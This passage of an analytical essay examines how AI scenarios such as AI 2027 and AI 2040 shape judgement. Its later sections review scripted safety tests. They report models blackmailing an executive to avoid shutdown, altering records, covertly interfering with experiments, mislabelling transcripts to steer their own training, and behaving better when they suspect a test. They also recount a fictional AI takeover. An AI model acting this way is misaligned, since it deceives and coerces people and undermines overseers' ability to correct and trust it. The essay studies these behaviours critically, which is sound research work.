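A story's use of literary technique also doesn't show whether its forecasts are right. Marcus expected agents like Agent-1 in *AI 2027* to remain at the demonstration stage for years, but by late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. A reader who dismissed the scenario's forecast of such agents because it sounded like a thriller would have been wrong.

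There is also a good case for vividness, because people give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has spelled out for them, as the mechanics did with the missing branches of the fault tree. An official who reads that an AI could "undermine human oversight" might have no idea what this would involve. If she reads a scene in which a model writes the software that will monitor its successor, she can understand and question that possibility without accepting the author's date or probability.

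Marcus mostly approves of the aim behind the scenario, since he thinks too many people are passive about AI, but he worries that it will backfire. He argues that stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money, and that a plot about rivalry with China encourages both governments to race. If he is right, a story could make the danger worse even if it gives readers an accurate picture of it.

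### Explaining a different ending

The best-known remedy is to have people explain another outcome as well. Hirt and Markman tested this on 307 students. Each student read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw their answers to four questions about taking risks. Both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the information showed no connection between taking risks and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might not matter. Others explained two of these possibilities, and a control group did mathematics problems.

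All of them then estimated the correlation between taking risks and success, from −1 to 1.

| What students explained | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 0.32 |
| Only why risk-takers do better | 0.65 |
| Only why it makes no difference | 0.29 |
| Only why risk-takers do worse | −0.17 |
| Any two of the three | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Writing one explanation moved students' estimates a long way, and writing a second brought them back to the level of the control group. This happened even when the second explanation was not the opposite of the first. Students who explained why risk-takers do better and then why risk makes no difference gave similar estimates to those who explained both extremes. Hirt and Markman concluded that the second task had prompted students to consider further possibilities on their own. In their written reasons, students mentioned the relationships they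 had been asked to explain and other relationships about equally often, which supports this conclusion.

So a reader of the blackout story can usefully consider alternatives besides the rescue. She could explain how the flaw causes a brief fault that nobody notices, or how the operator delays the software because of cost.

But the remedy only removed the effect of the explanation. The control group's estimate of 0.32 was already too high given the information they had seen, presumably because students already believed that good firefighters take risks. Similarly, a reader who had exaggerated fears about AI before reading a scenario would still have them after explaining a second ending.

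The remedy also fails in several situations, including when the alternative is implausible, as Hirt and Markman found in a later experiment. A far-fetched rescue might leave the reader as convinced of the blackout as before.

Naming an alternative may not be enough either. Koehler and Harvey asked some of their observers to write down another country that might be the right answer before they judged someone else's guess. These observers' confidence averaged 52%, no lower than the 50% average among observers who had not done so. Hirt and Markman's students had to explain how the alternative could be true, which takes more thought and may be why the exercise worked. Koriat and colleagues also found that their students' inflated predictions were hard to correct by having the students consider other answers. They suggest that each outcome changes how people see the starting conditions, so two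 incompatible outcomes can both seem likely. Someone who read both the blackout and the rescue stories could find each convincing.

The order in which people consider reasons can also matter. In a 1984 experiment that Koriat and colleagues describe, people listed reasons why an event might and might not happen, and the side they considered first influenced their judgement more. Asking for many alternatives could also backfire. In a 1991 study, people asked to recall 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall six, apparently because finding 12 was hard. A reader who struggles to invent a dozen ways to avoid a blackout might similarly conclude that it is almost unavoidable.

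Finally, having several good explanations can make people feel that they already know enough. In *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, Litchfield and Fan (2007) gave people an open-ended problem in which a manager at a burger chain complains that her employees keep stealing food. Those who came up with more than one explanation gave more detailed alternatives and were more willing to delay action while they looked for information. But Litchfield and Fan also found signs that people with several good explanations felt less need for more data. A minister who has read two persuasive stories about grid software might feel well informed and never ask anyone to test the auditors.

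## Scenarios in which one author writes both the failure and the success

Readers who work out how a scenario could end differently are less likely to be overly persuaded by the first ending. The two endings of *AI 2027* may offer less of this protection than they seem to, because the same five people wrote both and decided what differs between them and what stays the same. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the group's own plan succeeds. It also includes shorter stories about several rival plans.

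### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Both endings start from the same dilemma, which the AI Futures Project later summarised. OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-4 to speed up its AI research 50-fold, but can't tell whether Agent-4 is *aligned*, meaning it has the aims its makers intended. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. If the company carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4, but shutting the model down would cripple OpenBrain's research and give up its lead.

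In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. A later AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. According to Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the "slowdown" ending depends on the United States holding back at a critical moment to make sure that people can understand how its most advanced AI thinks. Humanity survives in what Buterin describes as utopia from the American point of view, but very few people end up with power. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describes the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

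If Kokotajlo and colleagues started from "roughly the same premises" and aimed for a happier outcome only when they added the slowdown ending, the two endings deserve different weight. The race ending reflects what they found most plausible at each step. The slowdown had to end better, so Pearl's complaint about writers who work backwards from a fixed ending fits it fairly well. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, compares the slowdown to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and says Kokotajlo and colleagues made things turn out well to show that this was possible in theory.

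Putting the endings side by side also makes OpenBrain's choice look more decisive than the authors think. In the stories, racing kills everyone and slowing down saves them. *AI 2040* returns to both paths and gives odds, which Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports in detail. Eli Lifland, who worked on both scenarios, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% if companies race and 40% if the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety. On those figures, slowing down cuts the risk from 75% to 60%. Among his co-authors, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put the risk of takeover under a slowdown at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt, who joined for the second scenario, puts it at about 20%.

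Several other assumptions in *AI 2027* are load-bearing, and both endings share them:

- **The rival is close behind.** If DeepCent were two years behind, OpenBrain could pause at little cost.
- **Agent-4 is misaligned.** If it were aligned, carrying on would not lead to extinction, although whoever controlled it could become far too powerful.
- **AI speeds up AI research enormously.** If the gain were much smaller, people would have longer to find and repair a fault before the next model arrived.
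- **Nobody can defend themselves.** If other people and their AI systems could resist Consensus-1, it could not kill everyone so easily.

Comparing the endings cannot test any of these. The same would be true of the power-grid story if its two endings differed only in whether an auditor ran a test using the records of an old storm. Readers would conclude that the outcome depended entirely on the auditor, and might never ask whether somebody could have disconnected the line by hand.

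### Why does only one side get stronger?

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the last of these assumptions. He expects superhuman AI to take longer than it does in the scenario, but accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Even in the race ending, people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so it is odd that they are still so easy to infect in 2030.

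He makes a rough calculation for airborne diseases. Better ventilation and filtering might cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5:

**4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18**

Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Defences that cut transmission by a factor of 18 would reduce that to 0.83, and the outbreak would die out because each case would lead to less than one new case on average. A designed disease could be more contagious. If each case would otherwise infect 40 people, the same defences would reduce the number only to 2.2, and the disease would keep spreading. Buterin anticipates this objection and says his figures are far from the best that technology could achieve. He also proposes sensors that recognise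 unfamiliar viruses. These might matter more than filters, because the attack in *AI 2027* works only if nobody notices the infection until it is everywhere.

The defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might decide against an attack with a high chance of partly failing. Buterin admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), but he doubts that either would give the AI a quick and complete victory.

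He also names three conditions for this to work. Consensus-1 must not control every force responsible for physical security, it must not be able to hack them all at once, and it must not persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. He is optimistic about preventing such hacking because software developers could use equally capable AI to find flaws before releasing their code. He wants people to have their own AI systems that check what others tell them, to guard against persuasion.

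The condition about physical security is the hardest to meet. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the project's tabletop exercises people usually put AI systems in charge of more and more things to beat their rivals, until a misaligned AI could easily take over. This is probably the best available reply to Buterin, though Kokotajlo wasn't answering him. Filters and sensors offer little protection if the attacker runs them. But the reply works only if no independent AI remains to help people. DeepCent's AI starts just two months behind OpenBrain's, so the race ending also requires that AI to fail to protect anyone.

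This disagreement affects policy. If nobody can resist a superintelligence, the only hope is to make the leading AI benevolent, and both endings of *AI 2027* suggest this. If Vitalik Buterin is right, helping one well-meaning developer get far ahead is itself dangerous, because people would have no way to resist if its AI were misaligned. He would still slow AI development, but also spread capable AI and defensive technology widely, a policy that neither ending depicts.

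### How scenario scrutiny works

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and then turned to recommendations. It tests these with a method it calls *scenario scrutiny*: the supporters of a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and look for the places where the story gets into trouble. In practice there are five steps:

1. Describe the policy concretely enough for people in a story to carry it out.
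2. Write down what happens next, and keep going.
3. At each point, ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests, given what everyone else is doing.
4. Ask "what if?" about the assumptions. For example, what if the head of the company secretly wants to be a dictator?
5. Change the policy or the story wherever they conflict, and get outsiders to look for gaps.

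The AI Futures Project gives examples of six flaws that this can expose.

| Flaw | Example of a proposal | Question that exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant words with little content | Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | What would that look like in practice? |
| Bad analogy | Retrain workers, as governments did after earlier inventions | What if AI can do the new jobs too? |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | What would the United States do with a one-year lead? |
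| People who ignore their own interests | Sign an international safety agreement | Who would gain by breaking it? |
| Inconsistency | Pause before AI can program better than people | How would each country check on the other? |
| Missing the main problem | Make AI companies legally liable for harm | Would this change what OpenBrain does about Agent-4? |

The project found an inconsistency in its own draft, which relied on verification technology that nobody had built. Kokotajlo has since explained that a pause would be possible without that technology, because inspectors could visit the data centres and check by hand that the chips were cold and switched off. But those chips would earn nothing while engineers built data centres that outsiders could monitor, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months. He estimates that developing and making the first verification hardware would cost less than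 $10 billion. The method worked well here because it replaced a vague hope about trust with estimates of cost and delay that engineers can check.

The liability example shows a limitation: the choice of background story strongly influences which policies look useful. Legal liability looks useless in the middle of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must decide what to do about Agent-4 before DeepCent catches up. It might look much better in a story about criminals using AI, since courts could still make the developer pay. The project accepts this limitation and says that people can at least argue openly about which future is more plausible. For smaller policies, it also usefully asks how far the writer had to change her best-guess story before the policy made any difference.

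Asking about equilibrium has a weakness too. One reader of the project's essay objected that national leaders often act from pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests could miss what leaders do. The project partly anticipated this, saying that people may act against their interests through ignorance or poor coordination, but that a writer should then explain why.

The project considers a plausible success story necessary but not sufficient, like the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client can fairly reject a builder who has no blueprint, but shouldn't hire a builder just for having one. This standard seems right for large plans, but too strict for a small measure that was never meant to change the outcome. It also relies a good deal on the writer's honesty. The project warns that being concrete can make writers more confident while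 they remain confused about the parts they glossed over.

### What *AI 2040* recommends, predicts and assumes

In the 90-page *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project tries to put its own plan through this test. The launch post, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the new president proposes international cooperation, which China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare what they have, developers pause training new models, and most of the world joins a "Consortium".

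Research restarts in 2030 under four principles: governments slow AI down whenever safety requires it, developers publish almost all their research, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and progress must be reversible. To meet the last principle, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side can reach them. If the deal collapses, both countries lose the computing power they have added. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and development pauses again while researchers work on alignment. The move to superintelligence resumes in 2040.

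The project *recommends* the deal and its rules. It *predicts* what would follow, including economic growth of about 50% in 2032. It *assumes* that both governments choose the deal in 2029. The project gives reasons why the governments might do so, such as China's fear of what the United States would do with superintelligence, but doesn't consider this likely.

Some details don't fit neatly under any of these headings. In the story, every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 from fees on computing and robots, while people in other countries receive $1,200 on average. The authors call the gap "a concession to political reality". Kokotajlo says he recommends the payments but would like them to be equal in the long run, so the same passage contains a recommendation and a prediction he dislikes.

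The project also compared Plan A with its rivals. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029, and the range of odds five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
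| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range, 5–20%, for Plan A or something like it. Lawfare also reports that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate. Multiplying the range in the table by Lifland's 42% gives a chance of about 1% to 6% that governments adopt Plan A and it leads to a great future. The exact events in the story are far less likely.

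Plan A can still be a good recommendation even if it is unlikely to be adopted. What matters is how outcomes with the plan compare with outcomes without it. By Lifland's figures, a great future is 32 percentage points more likely under Plan A than under Plan D. If campaigning made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the chance of a great future would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

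Governments capable of agreeing to Plan A would probably be more careful than average whatever they did, so part of the 32-point difference may reflect those governments rather than the plan itself. The authors also disagree much more about racing (Plan D) than about their own plan. Their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 10% to 55% under Plan D, but only from 70% to 81% under Plan A.

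The rival plans also got less detail. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one author said that the shorter scenarios "trailed off, ending ambiguously". The experiments on unpacking found that people tend to give more weight to possibilities that are spelled out, so a reader may favour Plan A partly because it is easier to picture.

This matters most for a fifth alternative, Plan S, which would halt frontier development indefinitely. The authors say it might be better than Plan A. They reject it mainly because, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and might restart the race in worse conditions. Secret projects could also overtake everyone who had stopped. The choice between the two plans therefore depends heavily on how long an international deal can last. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan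 S if he became convinced such deals could stay stable for decades.

Plan A also needs a durable deal, since eleven years pass between the agreement in 2029 and the return to superintelligence in 2040. Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, considers the deal's collapse the biggest risk. He notes that nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but that the last one expired in 2026 and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

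For the same reason, the plan may depend on the economic forecast. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic. Zvi calls the projections overly optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. The inspections would, since they don't depend on growth. But he also says the authors want AI progress to continue partly so that people benefit somewhat from the deal and keep supporting it. With much slower growth, there would be far less money to share, and the deal might be harder to keep.

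*AI 2040* uses 2030 as its default date for the full automation of AI research, which was closer to Larsen's view when the group started writing. In July 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. If it does, the deal in the story would come too late to slow it down.

### Richard Ngo's critique

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, advised the AI Futures Project part-time for about a year, mostly by criticising drafts of *AI 2040*. The group asked him to write up his remaining objections for publication alongside the launch. He disclosed that it had paid him to develop and write them, and warned readers not to treat him as fully unbiased. The group did not review his text. Payment would be more likely to soften his criticism than sharpen it, but what he wrote is still quite critical.

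Ngo's first objection is that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. Its writers leave out events they find implausible or dislike, so readers can't tell why any given event is included. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they start handing over control in 2040. This could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest one to persuade people to accept. Ngo wants a far slower handover. If the authors agree with him but think a slower handover is politically impossible, readers can't learn that from the story.

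He also worries that the story could make a slower handover harder. When people known for their caution publish a plan that hands power to AI by 2040, anyone who asks for more time looks extreme. He suggested removing every date after the deal. Zvi disagrees, arguing that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates, which is probably true. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the authors' hopes from their expectations. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about the problem, which the group had noticed before the launch and could have done more to fix.

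Ngo's second objection concerns China. He expects that well before superintelligence arrives, leaders in both countries will fear that AI threatens their hold on power, and will therefore be cautious. He argues that a story about defusing a race treats racing as natural and may encourage it. Larsen answers that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a plan has to acknowledge it. Both could be right, since a scenario can describe an attitude accurately and still reinforce it.

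Ngo also argued that a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation. Within three weeks of publication, Kokotajlo said he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He now thinks this order is more plausible and a better strategy, and credits feedback from several people. The group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation on 5 August. The order of events was still wrong after 90 pages of writing, which is a good reason to show a success story to critics before relying on it.

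The third objection is that the scenarios too readily assume a sudden leap in AI's power. Ngo argued that AI's test scores had improved much faster than its effects on the world, and that anyone who predicts a leap should explain why this gap would close. Kokotajlo replied that AI was already speeding up AI research, which is an effect on the world, and that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. His reply has become stronger since, because AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. But Ngo is right that the assumption affects the whole comparison. If AI gained power gradually, even racing would leave more time to correct mistakes, and the difference between Plans A and D would probably shrink.

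### Can a stress test assume the politics it needs?

Many readers of *AI 2040* object that neither the United States nor China would ever agree to the deal. Zvi lists these two complaints first and answers both with "Not with that attitude". Alexander calls the plan a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks it is worth recommending what would actually be good, even to people who probably won't listen. These are reasonable defences of a recommendation, but they don't answer the narrower objection that someone writing a stress test can't assume away the part of the plan most likely to fail.

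The parts of Plan A that seem least likely are political. When Kokotajlo was asked what was least likely to happen, he named a major deal with China, a significant slowdown by the companies and the publication of all AI research, and he thought the last was probably the least likely. The story includes all three. Even the project's tabletop exercises for Plan A began by telling the players that the US and Chinese governments both wanted a deal.

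Some of these assumptions are legitimate. An engineer testing a bridge design assumes the bridge will be built and asks whether it can carry a heavy lorry. Similarly, the authors can assume that both governments sign in 2029 and ask whether the deal would work, provided they present the answer as conditional, as Lifland does with his 72%. But they can't also assume that governments will act wisely for the next eleven years, because that is what the scenario should test.

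One episode in the story seems to make that assumption. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and yelling on both sides, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan has no way to settle such disputes other than destroying each other's data centres. Its author can't tell whether the sensible outcome is a forecast or a hope.

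The critic adds that destroying data centres would be a poor deterrent. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Nothing comparable would show that another country's AI research had become dangerous, and experts would disagree about whether it had. A government might even destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as its rival's economy depending on them more than its own.

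One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better procedure, and thought that even a loose agreement would improve on the status quo. That may be true once the agreement exists, but the critic's point was that governments would hesitate to give a rival power over their economies without knowing how disputes would end. Asking "what happens next?" should reveal this sort of problem, but in this case an outsider had to press it.

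In the same exchange, the critic questioned China's reasons for signing. In the story, China is behind and afraid of falling further behind. The critic put the American lead in mid-2026 at perhaps eight months and wasn't sure it would grow. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both governments must want a deal at the same time, and a change that makes one keener could make the other lose interest.

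The deal would also have to last through the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, which come before the story's handover. If each election had an 80% chance of producing a president who kept to the deal, the chance that both did would be 64%, before allowing for changes in China or a war over Taiwan. Kokotajlo recalls about two exercises in which a new American administration dropped the limits and misaligned AI then took over.

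The group also wrote branches in which Plan A goes wrong. In one, regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe, which Kokotajlo considers the most likely way for the plan to fail. In another, China cheats on a large scale. These branches test the plan better than the main story does, because the group was looking for ways the plan could fail when writing them. A similar branch could begin before the signing, with today's Congress and companies, and show what would persuade each of them to change course.

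## Scripted scenarios in tests of AI models

In the branches where Plan A goes wrong, the AI Futures Project decided what the regulators, China and the AI did. In a scripted test, the author invents the situation but doesn't decide what the AI does, because a real AI model responds to it.

The power-grid story would be easy to turn into a scripted test. Researchers could invent an electricity company, tell a model that it writes the company's software, and let it find a serious flaw in its own code the night before an audit. They would have to choose the model's goal, since "keep the lights on" and "pass the audit at all costs" may produce different behaviour. They would also choose how much pressure to apply, perhaps with an email saying that the company will replace the model if the software fails. They would decide whether the model can write to the auditors, ask for a delay or only submit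 the code. They would also need a rule for scoring the response, which would have to settle, for example, whether mentioning the flaw in the last line of a long report counts as hiding it.

Suppose the model hides the flaw in 60 runs out of 100. This is much better evidence than the blackout story, because the researchers could not get that result just by wanting it. A model that always reported flaws would have scored zero on the same script. The result is an existence proof, and it also gives a rate for this particular script. But the amount of harm at real companies depends on something else too:

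**harm per task = chance that a task creates such a situation × chance that the model then acts harmfully**

The test estimates only the second factor, and only if the model behaves at work as it does in the test. At a 60% rate, a billion tasks would produce 60 hidden flaws if one task in 10 million puts a model in this position, and 600,000 if one in 1,000 does. The test also stops at the model's response, so it can't show whether the auditors would have found the flaw or whether the region would have lost power.

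### Anthropic's blackmail test

The best-known scripted test comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. ("Agentic" means the model could take actions, such as sending emails.) In one version, a model answered a company's email and had been given the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company's new leaders had decided to shut the model down, and that Kyle, the man responsible for doing it, was having an affair.

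Models from many developers sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a May 2026 retrospective on the study, reports that Claude Opus 4, one of the company's most capable models at the time, did so in up to 96% of runs. Other scripts gave models the opportunity to commit corporate espionage or murder, and some models took it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical post with that title, quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model called using the affair "an ethical gray area", acknowledged that this could count as blackmail, and then put its goal first. The post also quotes a model that decided against blackmail after working through its options. That model noted that a colleague had already tried and failed to persuade Kyle, that the chief executive had approved the shutdown, and that it had access only to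 email.

The script had therefore closed off most of the legitimate ways to pursue the goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the researchers who ran the study acknowledge both this and the strong pressure the script put on the model in their supplementary material. The model could still have accepted the shutdown, as the second model did. The 96% figure refutes any claim that safety training had made Opus 4 unwilling to blackmail people, but it gives little idea of how often the model would do so in an ordinary office.

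Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test, but Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence. In the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic declined to give full results for the blackmail script and two similar ones. It explained, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, that the model had often written that it seemed to be in a test, so its behaviour there might not be representative. Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 and a related model, Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios that closely resembled the test.

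Training a model on near-copies of a test can raise its score more than it improves the model's behaviour in general. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. It reduced misbehaviour in the scripted tests as much as a set of near-copies 28 times as large, and it led to better scores on a broader assessment. The perfect scores of later models are more convincing because Anthropic did not train those models on near-copies.

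*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) replicated the blackmail and espionage scripts to test a way of prompting models to reason about ethics. The researchers registered a prediction that the method would reduce harmful actions, and stated in advance that the test could not measure its effect if the models did nothing harmful without it. Every model clearly refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail script, some responses reached the length limit partway through what looked like refusals. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder scripts that fewer people have written about. This seems right, since a newer model may have learned about the original test from its training data.

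### New scripts and different rankings

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the original study with new scripts. In one, a model works on a training experiment at an AI company after objecting to it on ethical grounds. In another, the founder of a start-up that is closing down wants help concealing a suspicious payment to himself. In a third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result. Lynch and colleagues ran each script 20 times per model. For six of the models, the table gives the number of runs in which the model did something seriously wrong.

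| Model | Interfered with the experiment without permission | Altered records to hide the payment | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 (11 covertly) | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 (1 covertly) | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they were searching for failures and adjusted the scripts while watching how particular models responded. A model may have a low figure only because they had not found the version of the script that would make it fail. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By their statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave up to 16% of the time on that script.

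The models' ranking also changes from one script to the next. Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records, but it interfered with the experiment more often than GPT-5.5 did. Someone who published only one of these tests could make either model look safer. Choosing which test to publish gives an author less control than choosing an ending, but it can matter just as much to a company deciding which model to buy.

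The researchers didn't score the runs by hand. They gave the transcripts to GPT-5.5, which therefore also judged its own behaviour.

### The ape-language comparison

In the 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But Terrace counted Nim's signs and recorded his sessions, and he found from the videos that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated a request for an orange. He may have been signing only to get food.

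Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that research on AI *scheming* is repeating these mistakes. A model schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The group criticizes researchers for relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results as if models had human motives. It does not argue that future models are unlikely to scheme.

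Their main example of an anecdote comes from the GPT-4 system card, which reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), and had pretended to be blind. The New York Times repeated the story in an article titled "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". Most retellings leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4, which could not do so itself. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

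An expected result can look alarming when a study lacks controls. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, though it is also what anyone would expect from models that follow instructions.

Some tests give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes carries on working, researchers may report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues propose checking such results by recreating the conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend dessert A and also let it know that dessert B is better, and nobody would see a threat to humanity if it wavered between the desserts in the same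 way.

This would be a useful control, though the shutdown result would still be a safety concern if the rates were equal. A model that wavered as often over an order to stop as over a dessert menu would probably have no special drive to survive, but nobody could rely on it to stop.

The objection to mentalistic language has a similar limit. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone. They are right that a performance shows little about an actor's beliefs, but the emails a model sends from a real account are real even if it is playing a part.

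### How a control condition can help

One of Lynch and colleagues' experiments has the kind of control that the critique asks for. They showed AI models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked them to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the order. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Then they varied one sentence, about how a developer would use the label:

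| What the models read | Wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled non-compliant | 74% | 86% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled compliant | 3% | 17% |

The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference. This conclusion doesn't require deciding what a model "wants". The scoring rule also had a large effect. When Lynch and colleagues defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the first condition fell from 86% to 7%, mostly because it stopped giving a usable label.

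The transcripts were far from neutral. All of them showed a Claude model refusing to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, which are refusals that Claude models may be especially likely to defend. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11% of cases in the first condition, but it might have made more errors with refusals that it was more likely to defend.

Some researchers would defend anecdotes even without such controls, arguing that one alarming case is enough when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but they compare a single case to a tennis player calling a serve out when it was in. The player may have cheated or made a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. They also oppose accepting weaker evidence because the stakes are high, which they think encourages groupthink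 and damages the field's credibility.

High stakes should affect decisions about using a model, but not estimates of how likely it is to cause harm. A grid operator who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model would sabotage the grid's software should not raise that estimate to 20% because blackouts are terrible. The operator can keep the estimate at 2% and still refuse to use the model.

Some testers already make only modest claims. Summerfield and colleagues quote a team whose model traded on inside information and then lied about it. The team treated this as proof that such behaviour was possible and drew no conclusion about how likely it was in practice.

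### When a model takes the situation for a test

A model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Let r be the share of runs in which it takes the script for a test, a its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others:

**measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b**

Testers usually want to know how often a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. Suppose that rate is 20%, and the model never misbehaves when it does suspect one. If it suspects a test half the time, the measured rate of misbehavior is 10%. If its successor has the same underlying 20% rate but suspects a test 90% of the time, the measured rate falls to 2%.

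Something like this may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that its low deception rates were partly due to it recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that patterns associated with "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and appeared when the model read the blackmail emails. In a later experiment that Lynch and colleagues cite, suppressing the internal signs of test recognition raised the blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

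That is still far below 96%, so test recognition may explain only a small part of the improvement since Opus 4. The 7% could be too low or too high, because the researchers may not have suppressed every sign of recognition and may have disrupted other things. The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5, which mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did, according to Anthropic's 2026 system card.

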